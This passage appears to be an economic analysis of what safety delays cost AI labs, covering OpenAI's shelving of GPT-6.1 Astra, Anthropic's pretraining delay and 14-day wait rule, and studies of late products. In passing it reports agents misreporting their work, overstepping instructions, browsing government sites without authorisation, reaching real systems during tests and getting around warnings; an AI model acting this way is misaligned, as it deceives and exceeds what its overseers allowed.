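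Jain described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult work and keeping it within its limits. Customers pay for agents that can work for hours without supervision, so the persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra more valuable seems to have contributed to the problem. But an agent that misreports its work is a worse product. A business that uses one to handle invoices has to check all its work, which removes much of the saving. OpenAI therefore gave up less than it would have by shelving an equally capable model that was dangerous only when criminals used it.

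### A cheaper model one day later

On September 29 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work. Astra stayed on sale as the flagship at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Sol cost a fifth as much, at $2 and $10.

OpenAI's claim holds better for some kinds of work than others. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol equalled Astra on a software engineering test and came within 2.1 points of it on a computer use test. Astra kept its lead on a test of scientific work, but it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. All of these results come from OpenAI.

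A cheaper model limits the cost of a delay mainly by giving customers a reason to stay. Suppose 100 businesses would each have spent $1,000 a month on GPT-6.1 Astra. Ninety are content to spend the same on GPT-6 Astra, and ten want something newer. If OpenAI has no alternative to offer and all ten leave, it loses $10,000 a month. If eight of them switch to Sol instead and use the same number of tokens, each pays $200, and OpenAI loses $8,400 a month. It also loses only two customers rather than ten, and the other eight can move to the next Astra without changing supplier.

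The older flagship brings in more revenue in this example because 90 customers keep paying full price. Sol would earn as much only if customers used five times as many tokens. OpenAI would presumably have sold Sol anyway, so the cost of the shelving doesn't include customers who would have chosen Sol over GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol also probably needs less computing power per token, which would make the lost profit smaller than the lost revenue.

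Sol was less safe than the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It failed 4.3 percent of a set of computer-use safety tests, compared with 2.4 percent for Astra and 17.4 percent for the previous Sol. In another set, it tried to get around warnings 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.4 percent for Astra. OpenAI still released Sol, which had improved on its predecessor, and withheld a model that was worse than its own predecessor. If a lab applies roughly that standard, it can usually keep something new on sale while it fixes its best model.

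### Revenue up to the end of September

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report citing one unnamed source, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Estimates of the company's run rate vary. Reuters put it at more than $40 billion in August, and a late September report from unnamed sources put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the figure was later lowered to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

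Under the accounting used for the quarterly figure, the $70 billion run rate can't be right. It implies $5.8 billion of revenue in September, which leaves only $4.2 billion for July and August combined. That is a run rate of about $25 billion, but Reuters reported more than $40 billion for those months. A $50 billion run rate fits much better. OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70 percent during the quarter, so if it ended at $50 billion, it started at no more than about $29 billion. A steady climb from $29 billion to $50 billion would bring in $9.9 billion over three months.

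| 2026 | OpenAI's run rate | Its flagship at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | at most $29bn | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mid-August | over $40bn | GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra on hold |
| End of September | about $50bn | GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| End of November | about $50bn | GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks old |

OpenAI was therefore growing quickly before it could sell Astra. Blake credits the quarter's growth in business sales to programming tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks. The Straits Times also mentions price cuts.

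Based on these figures, a rough upper estimate of the delay's cost is $1.2 billion. This assumes that Astra caused the entire $10 billion rise in the run rate between mid-August and the end of September, and would have caused it immediately if released earlier. Each of the six weeks of delay then cost about $190 million. The total is 12 percent of the quarter's revenue but only 0.1 percent of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. The true cost was probably much lower, because GPT-5.6 and the price cuts must account for some of the rise.

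### October and November

OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on December 3 that this was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the fourth quarter. In *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, Faisal (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter blamed a weak response to GPT-6.2. Both consumers and businesses had spent less than OpenAI expected.

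GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the stall, because OpenAI didn't release it until November 17. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it reached that tab about a week later. OpenAI had planned to be selling GPT-6.1 Astra as its new flagship in October and the first half of November. The shelving is therefore a possible cause of the stall, although the people who spoke to the *Journal* do not seem to have mentioned it.

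If $50 billion was 20 percent below the outlook, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion, so by the end of November it was short by roughly $1 billion a month. If the gap opened steadily, OpenAI had missed about $1 billion over the two months. That is an upper estimate of what the shelving has cost so far, because it attributes the whole shortfall to the shelving. If the gap stayed the same size for a year, the loss would be $12.5 billion, or 1 percent of OpenAI's valuation. The outlook may have been a target for the end of December, in which case OpenAI was less than 20 percent behind schedule in November.

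Competition accounts for some of the shortfall. Anthropic began releasing its Claude 5.5 models in late September, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone in mid-October. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), summarising the *Journal*'s report, names Anthropic as a second source of pressure. GPT-6.1 Astra might have helped OpenAI against these models, but its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not do so quickly. It came out between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's October window, a shorter wait than for any of the late models that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to build. If customers had been holding back their spending until a better flagship arrived, some of that spending should have appeared in late November, though two weeks is a short time to judge by.

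OpenAI was also making its models cheaper. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices were 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's, and that OpenAI claimed better results on a test of office work at less than a third of the cost. By that claim, a customer with a fixed amount of such work would pay OpenAI less than a third as much after upgrading. From the end of September, customers who moved down from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol also paid less for the same work. Sol kept customers from leaving, but it may also have helped to hold revenue flat even while they used OpenAI's models more. Ramp's October data is consistent with this, since spending on OpenAI rose 2 percent and the share of firms paying it did not change.

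Two details make the stall harder to interpret. In October OpenAI agreed to sell its models through Google Cloud. If a business moved its purchases there and spent the same amount, OpenAI's reported revenue could still fall, because OpenAI leaves out the cloud company's share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). On the other hand, 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* that advertising in ChatGPT was heading for $1 billion a year in August and had reached a run rate of $3 billion by early December. If the $50 billion includes advertising, the rest of the business may have shrunk a little.

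Users do not appear to have left in large numbers. ChatGPT's weekly users held steady from October to the start of December, and the number of paying users had risen slightly in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI kept its customers but failed to earn more from them, which looks more like a temporary loss than a lasting one.

### The funding round and the stock market listing

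In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report citing six people, attributes the cut to weaker demand than OpenAI expected.

The $150 billion difference is far larger than any plausible estimate of revenue lost to the holds. But OpenAI had asked for the $1.4 trillion valuation, and no investor is known to have paid it. If the value of the business has not changed, selling $20 billion of shares at the lower valuation means giving up 1.6 percent of the company instead of 1.4 percent, a difference worth about $2 billion.

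Exame attributes investors' doubts mainly to spending. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was about $13.5 billion including staff pay in shares, while Anthropic, with far more revenue, lost $567 million. Worries about the cost of AI had also pushed down the shares of Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI's losses would have raised hard questions with or without GPT-6.1 Astra, but the holds may have added to investors' doubts by slowing growth, since investors in the round had probably seen October's sales before the press reported them.

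OpenAI also delayed its stock market listing. It had filed in June and planned to list in 2026, but Altman ruled that out on September 15, and the company now aims for the first half of 2027. He cited safety and told CNBC two weeks later that "this is a time to put safety and mission first", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. He also wanted to avoid the pressures of being a newly public company. The company's losses were another good reason to wait, though a chief executive is less likely to say so in an interview. Altman announced the delay almost two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the shelving probably did not cause it. Staying private may have made the shelving easier, because OpenAI had no public share price to fall.

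OpenAI could afford a slow quarter. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year. At that pace the cash would last about three years. But OpenAI has reportedly committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade, and it can pay that only if it grows very quickly.

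OpenAI's own forecasts depend on growth resuming. The company told investors to expect $35 billion of revenue in 2026, 16 percent more than its earlier forecast, according to finanzen.at's *Is OpenAI Accidentally Making the Case for Anthropic?* (2026). That forecast is consistent with a stalled quarter. A flat fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, for a total of about $29 billion with the two quarters before it. That leaves roughly $6 billion for the first quarter, which is plausible. The forecast for 2027 is $105 billion, more than twice the current run rate, so a few more months without growth would do much more damage than the stall has done so far.

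### A lab that could afford to wait

OpenAI was gaining ground when it made both decisions. In August its run rate was rising by billions of dollars a month on models already on sale. The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was an upgrade to OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old at the time and had just put OpenAI briefly ahead of Anthropic in spending on Ramp and OpenRouter. A lab whose best model is eight months old and losing customers would give up much more by cancelling its replacement, and might not have a cheaper model ready the next day.

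Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra that week would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI. The company had recently admitted that its test agents had browsed US government websites without authorisation and tried to access one of them. Australia's prime minister had criticised it for being slow to report an intrusion into a public health portal. If customers had then found a newly released OpenAI model overstepping its instructions, regulators and business buyers would have had good reason to see a pattern. OpenAI therefore benefited more commercially from waiting than a lab without these recent incidents would have. Its apparent willingness to lose money for safety may partly have been ordinary commercial prudence.

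By December OpenAI was in a weaker position, with flat revenue and a funding round it was struggling to close. If another finished model showed warning signs, OpenAI would find it harder to wait than it did in either 2026 decision.

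## Anthropic delays training its next model, and its shares rise

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The company's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, closed 15.9 percent higher that day. The rise may not show that investors will forgive a safety delay, because the price had swung widely since the listing and several other things could have moved it that day. Anthropic is still a useful case because it had a public share price, unlike OpenAI when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and because it depends on selling models far more than Google or Meta does.

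### The delay in the filing and the delay in the essay

Anthropic first disclosed a training delay in its IPO filing on October 26. It had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without paying to train it. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

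Five weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to WPXI, Amodei added that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

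Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as the same delay, probably correctly. Both concern the next frontier model and the theft of its weights, and a company that decided in October to miss a November start could have described that decision either way. If the delays were separate, the model would be at least ten weeks late, and Amodei would have had good reason to mention the larger number in an essay about what Anthropic was giving up.

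Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. However, the filing disclosed that a partner had mistakenly left cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and that four models had reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning, which are separate measures from the pretraining delay. Amodei's statement can therefore be true, but the incidents gave Anthropic more reason than usual to raise its standards.

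### What else Anthropic held back

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News, reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to internal and customer launches.

The release hold could cost Anthropic money sooner than the training delay, because it applies to models that may be ready to sell. It probably cost little at first, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier and the models already on sale stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But Anthropic gave no end date, so if Google or OpenAI releases a much better model during the hold, Anthropic's customers won't know how long they would have to wait for a comparable one.

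Some of the changes will outlast the six weeks. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models for users) to safety-related work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of others had already moved, and that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

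Anthropic may lose more from the staff transfers than from the delay. The delay lasts six weeks, but if 100 of the transferred staff would have improved next year's models, Anthropic loses their work for as long as they stay in their new jobs. It could still reverse the decision. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

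He also thinks a careful company recovers some of its costs. He wrote that thousands of people have joined Anthropic, many because of a responsible practice it was known for. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in it. If rivals adopt a costly practice, it no longer puts Anthropic at a disadvantage.

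In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Even if the mechanism works, it seems better suited to policies that are easy to copy. A rival might well adopt embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab, as OpenAI did. Leaving a training cluster without its main job for six weeks is much harder to copy.

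### Why a late start costs less than a late release

A lab that holds back a finished model has already paid for it. According to an argument Willison (2026) published in June, the lab has only a few months after release to recover much of the cost.

This applies less to a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has not spent the money on the training run, and smaller experiments can continue in the meantime. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that this research would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. A run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic learned in November and December, so the model may come out later but be somewhat better than one trained on the original schedule. How much better depends on the researchers who remain, since Anthropic was moving others to different work.

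Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for pretraining for other work. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which comes to $2.3 billion over six weeks. If the reserved chips could replace a fifth of that, Anthropic would save about $460 million. The fifth is a guess, and chips in an isolated training cluster may not be suitable for serving customers.

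Any loss of sales will come much later. GPT-4 went on sale seven months after OpenAI finished training it. If Anthropic's next model takes three months to pretrain and another four to finish and test, starting in January instead of mid-November moves its release from June to August 2027. Revenue for the last quarter of 2026 therefore won't reflect any sales lost to the delay, and anyone who studies the loss will first have to work out what Anthropic would have released in the summer of 2027.

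### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Losing six weeks of research sets a lab back further when research is moving faster. At Anthropic's invitation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measured how fast the company's research was moving. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of research produce about as much improvement on such tasks as twelve weeks did in late 2025.

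The estimate is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate. METR takes no payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates have given it access to their models and free tokens.

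Well-specified tasks are also only part of what customers pay for. Tech Trenches' author, who uses Claude for programming, often avoided the newest model during the period METR measured because it ignored instructions or made things up. His experience and METR's measurements could both be accurate, since a model can get much better at problems with a clear right answer while becoming more annoying to work with. A lab that loses six weeks of progress on such problems may therefore lose less business than METR's figure suggests.

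### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's researchers use its latest models to build the next ones. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote code by hand at first, then used chatbots for short pieces, and by 2025 had agents that could write whole files. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. Amodei worries that this could lead to full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

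Anthropic therefore requires its staff to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. They may use it immediately for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, and says it gives people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one.

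METR's figures give a rough upper limit on what the rule costs. If Anthropic's research runs at twice last year's speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, research without that extra help would run at 1.2 times last year's speed. The lab would then lose 40 percent of its progress during the wait:

$$14 \times \frac{2 - 1.2}{2} = 5.6 \text{ days}$$

With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the estimated loss is 2.6 to 7.5 days. The true loss is smaller, because staff can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's improvement over it. Testing the model may take up part of the two weeks anyway. Even at 5.6 days each, delays to four frontier models a year would set Anthropic back by about three weeks in total.

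In the long run, a delay can hurt Anthropic more through lost research than through lost sales. A missed sale doesn't make its later software worse, but researchers would have used the delayed model to build the next one, so the delay can hold back later models too.

Suppose two labs follow the same path six weeks apart, and the speed of research doubles every year. The time between them stays the same, but the gap in ability widens. Measured in progress at today's speed, it grows from six weeks to 12 after a year and 24 after two. A customer who hardly notices the difference in 2027 might find it decisive in 2029. By contrast, the revenue lost from making sales six weeks later shrinks once growth slows.

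All this assumes that research keeps getting faster, and METR's estimate covers only one year. If the speed levels off, the gap stays at six weeks of progress, and the trailing lab can close it in 60 weeks by improving 10 percent faster than its rival. Anthropic seems to expect further acceleration, since Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that AI-driven research is central to its business plan. By the company's own reasoning, research time is the most valuable thing it can give up.

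### Whether six weeks is a lot

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over another US lab, and 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

But Anthropic did not clearly have such a lead in late November. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and led at least one independent ranking. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic therefore risked falling further behind Google, which showed no sign of slowing down.

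Anthropic's position against OpenAI was better. OpenAI had paused much of its own training in September, which it says hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor by waiting.

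Six weeks is also short compared with the eight months or so that labs lost, on average, when they struggled to build a model. Amodei is right that six weeks is a large share of a typical lead, but labs lose their leads too often for any of them to build a business on keeping one.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders did not see the November plan and will not see the January start, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that the company moved something, because a false filing would carry legal risk.

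Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay cost almost nothing. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That seems plausible for an outright lie, but employees are much less likely to expose a generous description of an ordinary gap between training runs. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the question by confirming the original start date. Mowshowitz doubts that the labs give such evaluators all the access they promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

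Some critics think that slowing down serves Anthropic's interests. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected in November that regulating frontier labs would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods more easily than a lab trying to catch up. Amodei proposes exempting smaller companies, but that would not help a newcomer once it reached the frontier.

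Anthropic's choice of waiting period suggests how much it thinks a lab would lose by waiting alone. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. By the same calculation as before, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set a lab back by at most 24 to 36 days of progress per model. If every lab lost that much, none would fall behind the others, but a lab that waited alone would lose much of a typical lead. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because it believes in the rule but fears its competitors, or because it wants credit for a small sacrifice.

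Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing to larger sacrifices, including holding back Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 to $106.45. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at about that time, so the rise added roughly $180 billion to $210 billion, depending on whether the $1.3 trillion already included it. Tech Trenches, writing about the morning's gain, concluded that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost.

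The 16 percent rise in Anthropic's shares is large enough to hide a negative reaction to the delay. The upper estimate is that a six-week delay would cost the company $2.75 billion a quarter. If that loss lasted a full year, it would total $11 billion, less than 1 percent of the company's value.

The shares also had little history to compare the rise with, since November 30 was only their seventh day of trading. Anthropic had reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day and had lost about a third of that by the time of the essay, an average fall of about 8 percent on each of the five trading days in between. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported the training delay on the day of the listing, so the news was already public during that fall. If the rise is taken as approval of the delay, the fall might be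 taken as disapproval, but neither conclusion is safe when a new share is moving this much.

Investors who had read the filing already knew the delay would last more than a month, so the essay contained less news than the headlines suggested. On November 30 they learned that the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended, and they learned about the release hold, the staff transfers and the 14-day rule. If anything, these details should have made investors more worried about revenue, so the essay is less likely to have caused the rise.

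The timing fits other explanations too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) has time stamps of 9:07 and 10:04 a.m. in New York, before and after the market opened at 9:30. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up about 7 percent that morning. They gained another 8 percent by the close, hours after the news was out. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares it adds, and other traders often buy ahead of them. Only Tech Trenches reports the MSCI change, but the change would explain a late rise better than the essay does.

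The same day, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which two major encryption standards rely on, according to Business Standard. Investors could have taken this as a sign that Anthropic had stronger models in reserve. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on superintelligence, which may have made competitors seem more likely to slow down too.

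Other AI shares may also have risen that Monday. Scripps News linked its story to a report that a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, into a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 percent. A rebound would have lifted Anthropic's shares whatever Amodei wrote. Estimating how much of the rise was a response to the delay requires first subtracting the rise in similar companies' shares. If those rose 5 percent, for example, about 11 percentage points of Anthropic's 15.9 percent rise would remain unexplained.

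The 7 percent rise that morning makes a large negative reaction to the delay unlikely. If investors had decided that a company willing to delay its next model for safety was worth 10 percent less, other factors would have had to raise the shares by almost 19 percent to produce that rise. If they had decided it was worth 1 percent less, other factors would have had to raise the shares by only about 8 percent, an ordinary move for these shares in their first two weeks.

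## What happened to late products in other industries

Studies of hundreds of late products in other industries are a better guide to what a delay costs than one company's share price on one day. Companies that announced a delay lost 5 to 12 percent of their market value on average. This finding is most relevant to delays like that of Gemini 3.5 Pro, where a company already selling AI models missed the date for a new one. Other research found that companies that entered a new market first rarely stayed ahead. That is more relevant to Google and Anthropic in 2022, which had no chatbot on the market when ChatGPT came out.

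### How investors react to a delay

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), by Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, examined 101 companies that announced between 1984 and 1991 that a product would miss its promised date. It found that the announcements reduced the companies' market value by an average of 5.25 percent, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

To get such a figure, researchers have to remove the part of the price change that would have happened anyway. They work out how a company's shares usually move with the whole market and subtract that from the actual change:

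$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

$R$ is the share's return that day and $R_m$ is the market's. $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and $\alpha$ is the share's usual daily return when the market's return is zero. The remainder, $AR$, is the abnormal return. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market and has an $\alpha$ of zero. If the market falls 2 percent, the share should fall 3 percent. If the share falls 8 percent instead, its abnormal return is −5 percent.

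The formula's result includes the effect of any other news about the company, such as a lawsuit or a new contract. Researchers average the results for many companies because unrelated good and bad news mostly cancels out, but Anthropic's 15.9 percent rise on November 30 is a single event. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, also estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from about 140 days of earlier prices, while Anthropic had only seven days of trading.

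Chen and colleagues studied 324 delay announcements by 200 companies between 1989 and 1997. Shares lost an average of 11.4 percent over the day of the announcement and the day before. The median loss was 4.06 percent, and the average was higher because some shares collapsed. The drug company Centocor lost 41 percent in one day after the US regulator said it lacked the data to approve the company's treatment for septic shock. More than a quarter of the delays involved pharmaceuticals, where a delay can mean that the product never goes on sale. A lab that holds back a working model will usually release it or a successor, so the median is probably a better guide to its loss.

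Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3 percent over Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Meta's fell slightly more than 2 percent over Behemoth. Both falls were smaller than that median, though neither figure is adjusted for the market. This fits the finding by Hendricks and Singhal that large and diversified companies lose less. Their finding also suggests that Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, would lose a larger share of its value. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 5.25 percent fall would be $68 billion, about six times the $11 billion in revenue that a six-week delay might cost over a year. The $68 billion probably overstates the cost of a safety hold, because an ordinary delay also gives investors reason to doubt that the company can build good products.

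The studies also cover only companies that announced a delay, usually after promising a date. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but a lab that never announces a date can wait without disappointing anyone. Hendricks and Singhal found some evidence that companies lost less if they estimated how long the delay would last. In the later sample, only 73 of the 324 announcements gave an estimate, and the median estimate was three months. This evidence suggests that Anthropic lost more from its hold on general releases by giving no end date.

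### Whether competitors gain

A delay can help competitors by sending them customers, or hurt them by revealing a problem that the whole industry shares. Intel's shares rose about 3 percent when AMD postponed a competing chip. When Centocor's drug ran into trouble, the shares of three other biotechnology companies fell along with Centocor's, presumably because investors thought the regulator might reject those companies' drugs too.

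Chen and colleagues found that when a company announced a delay, its competitors' shares fell by 0.28 percent on average. Because this small drop affected many companies, the competitors together lost an average of $179 million in 1989 dollars, compared with $122 million for the company announcing the delay.

The average is less reassuring for AI labs than it looks. A safety hold resembles Centocor's case if regulators are likely to stop the other labs too. In 2026 no regulator did so for long, and Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models while Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back. That is closer to AMD's delay, which left Intel free to sell its chips. The study also found that competitors did better when the industry was growing quickly or had many strong companies, and when they had more spare cash than the late company. AI is growing very quickly and has several strong labs. A lab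 with tens of billions of dollars in the bank is better protected than a small one, but these findings give some support to managers who fear that a delay will help competitors.

### Profits in the following years

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. In *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* (2008), Hendricks and Singhal examined the accounts of 450 companies. They found that median return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) fell by 2.7 to 3.4 percent over the three years around a delay, after allowing for how the companies would otherwise have done. Sales relative to assets fell by 5.9 to 11 percent.

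According to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*, Singhal thought software and hardware companies were especially vulnerable to delays because their products sell for only a short time, much of which a delay uses up, and because customers may buy from someone else. Both reasons apply to AI models, which sell for an even shorter time than most software did in those years.

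But the study can't separate the effect of a delay from the effects of its causes. Georgia Tech lists poor management, bad coordination between departments and a shortage of resources as common reasons for late products. Each of these would reduce profits even if the product came out on time. A lab that finishes a model on schedule and then holds it for safety tests may have none of these problems, so its profits should fall less.

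Georgia Tech estimated that Microsoft lost 10 percent of its expected sales from June to December 2006 because it delayed Windows Vista and Office 2007. Most of Microsoft's customers already used Windows and could not easily switch, so many of them probably bought the new versions later. Six months of sales data can't show how much of the loss was temporary.

### What happened to companies that were first

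Early research seemed to show that companies gained a lot from being first. Much of it used PIMS, a database of self-reported business data, in which pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent. Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* that PIMS left out companies that had failed. It also let companies decide whether they were pioneers, and 52 percent said they were.

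Golder and Tellis instead used old magazine articles and books to find which company sold the first product in each of 50 categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. They traced the results for 36 of the categories, and counted a company as having failed if it no longer sold the product under its original brand name.

| | Failed | Average market share | Still led the market |
|---|---|---|---|
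| Pioneers in PIMS | left out | about 29% | almost half |
| Pioneers in the historical records | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders in the historical records | 8% | 28% | 53% |

Leaving out failed pioneers explains about half of the gap in market share, because surviving pioneers averaged 19 percent. The rest probably comes from companies that wrongly remembered themselves as first. For example, 3M was selling a copying machine nine years before Xerox, though many people think of Xerox as the pioneer.

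An early leader is the company with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly. In categories that began after the Second World War, early leaders entered on average about five years after the pioneers. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to spotting the opportunity and spending heavily on it.

ChatGPT is better described as an early leader than as a pioneer. Character.AI had opened its chatbot to the public about two months earlier and never led the market. This makes it less likely that Anthropic or Google would have won simply by releasing first. But more than half of the early leaders were still ahead in 1990, often after many decades, so catching up with ChatGPT may be very difficult.

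Market share is an incomplete measure of success because, as Golder and Tellis acknowledge, a pioneer that failed may have made good profits first. But UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that being first reduced long-term profits on average.

### The conditions for a lasting lead

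In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained that a company could benefit from being first by getting ahead in technology, taking control of scarce assets, or winning customers who would then find it hard to switch. In a later encyclopedia entry, *First Mover Advantage*, Lieberman added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. He argued that a lead will not last unless at least one of these conditions holds.

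A company needs patents, secrecy or faster learning to keep a technical lead, and Lieberman thought keeping one was hard in fast-moving industries. It is very hard in AI, where the best model usually keeps its place for only about seven weeks. Faster learning may still help a lab stay ahead, because the lab can use its strongest model to build the next one, but it can do that without selling the model.

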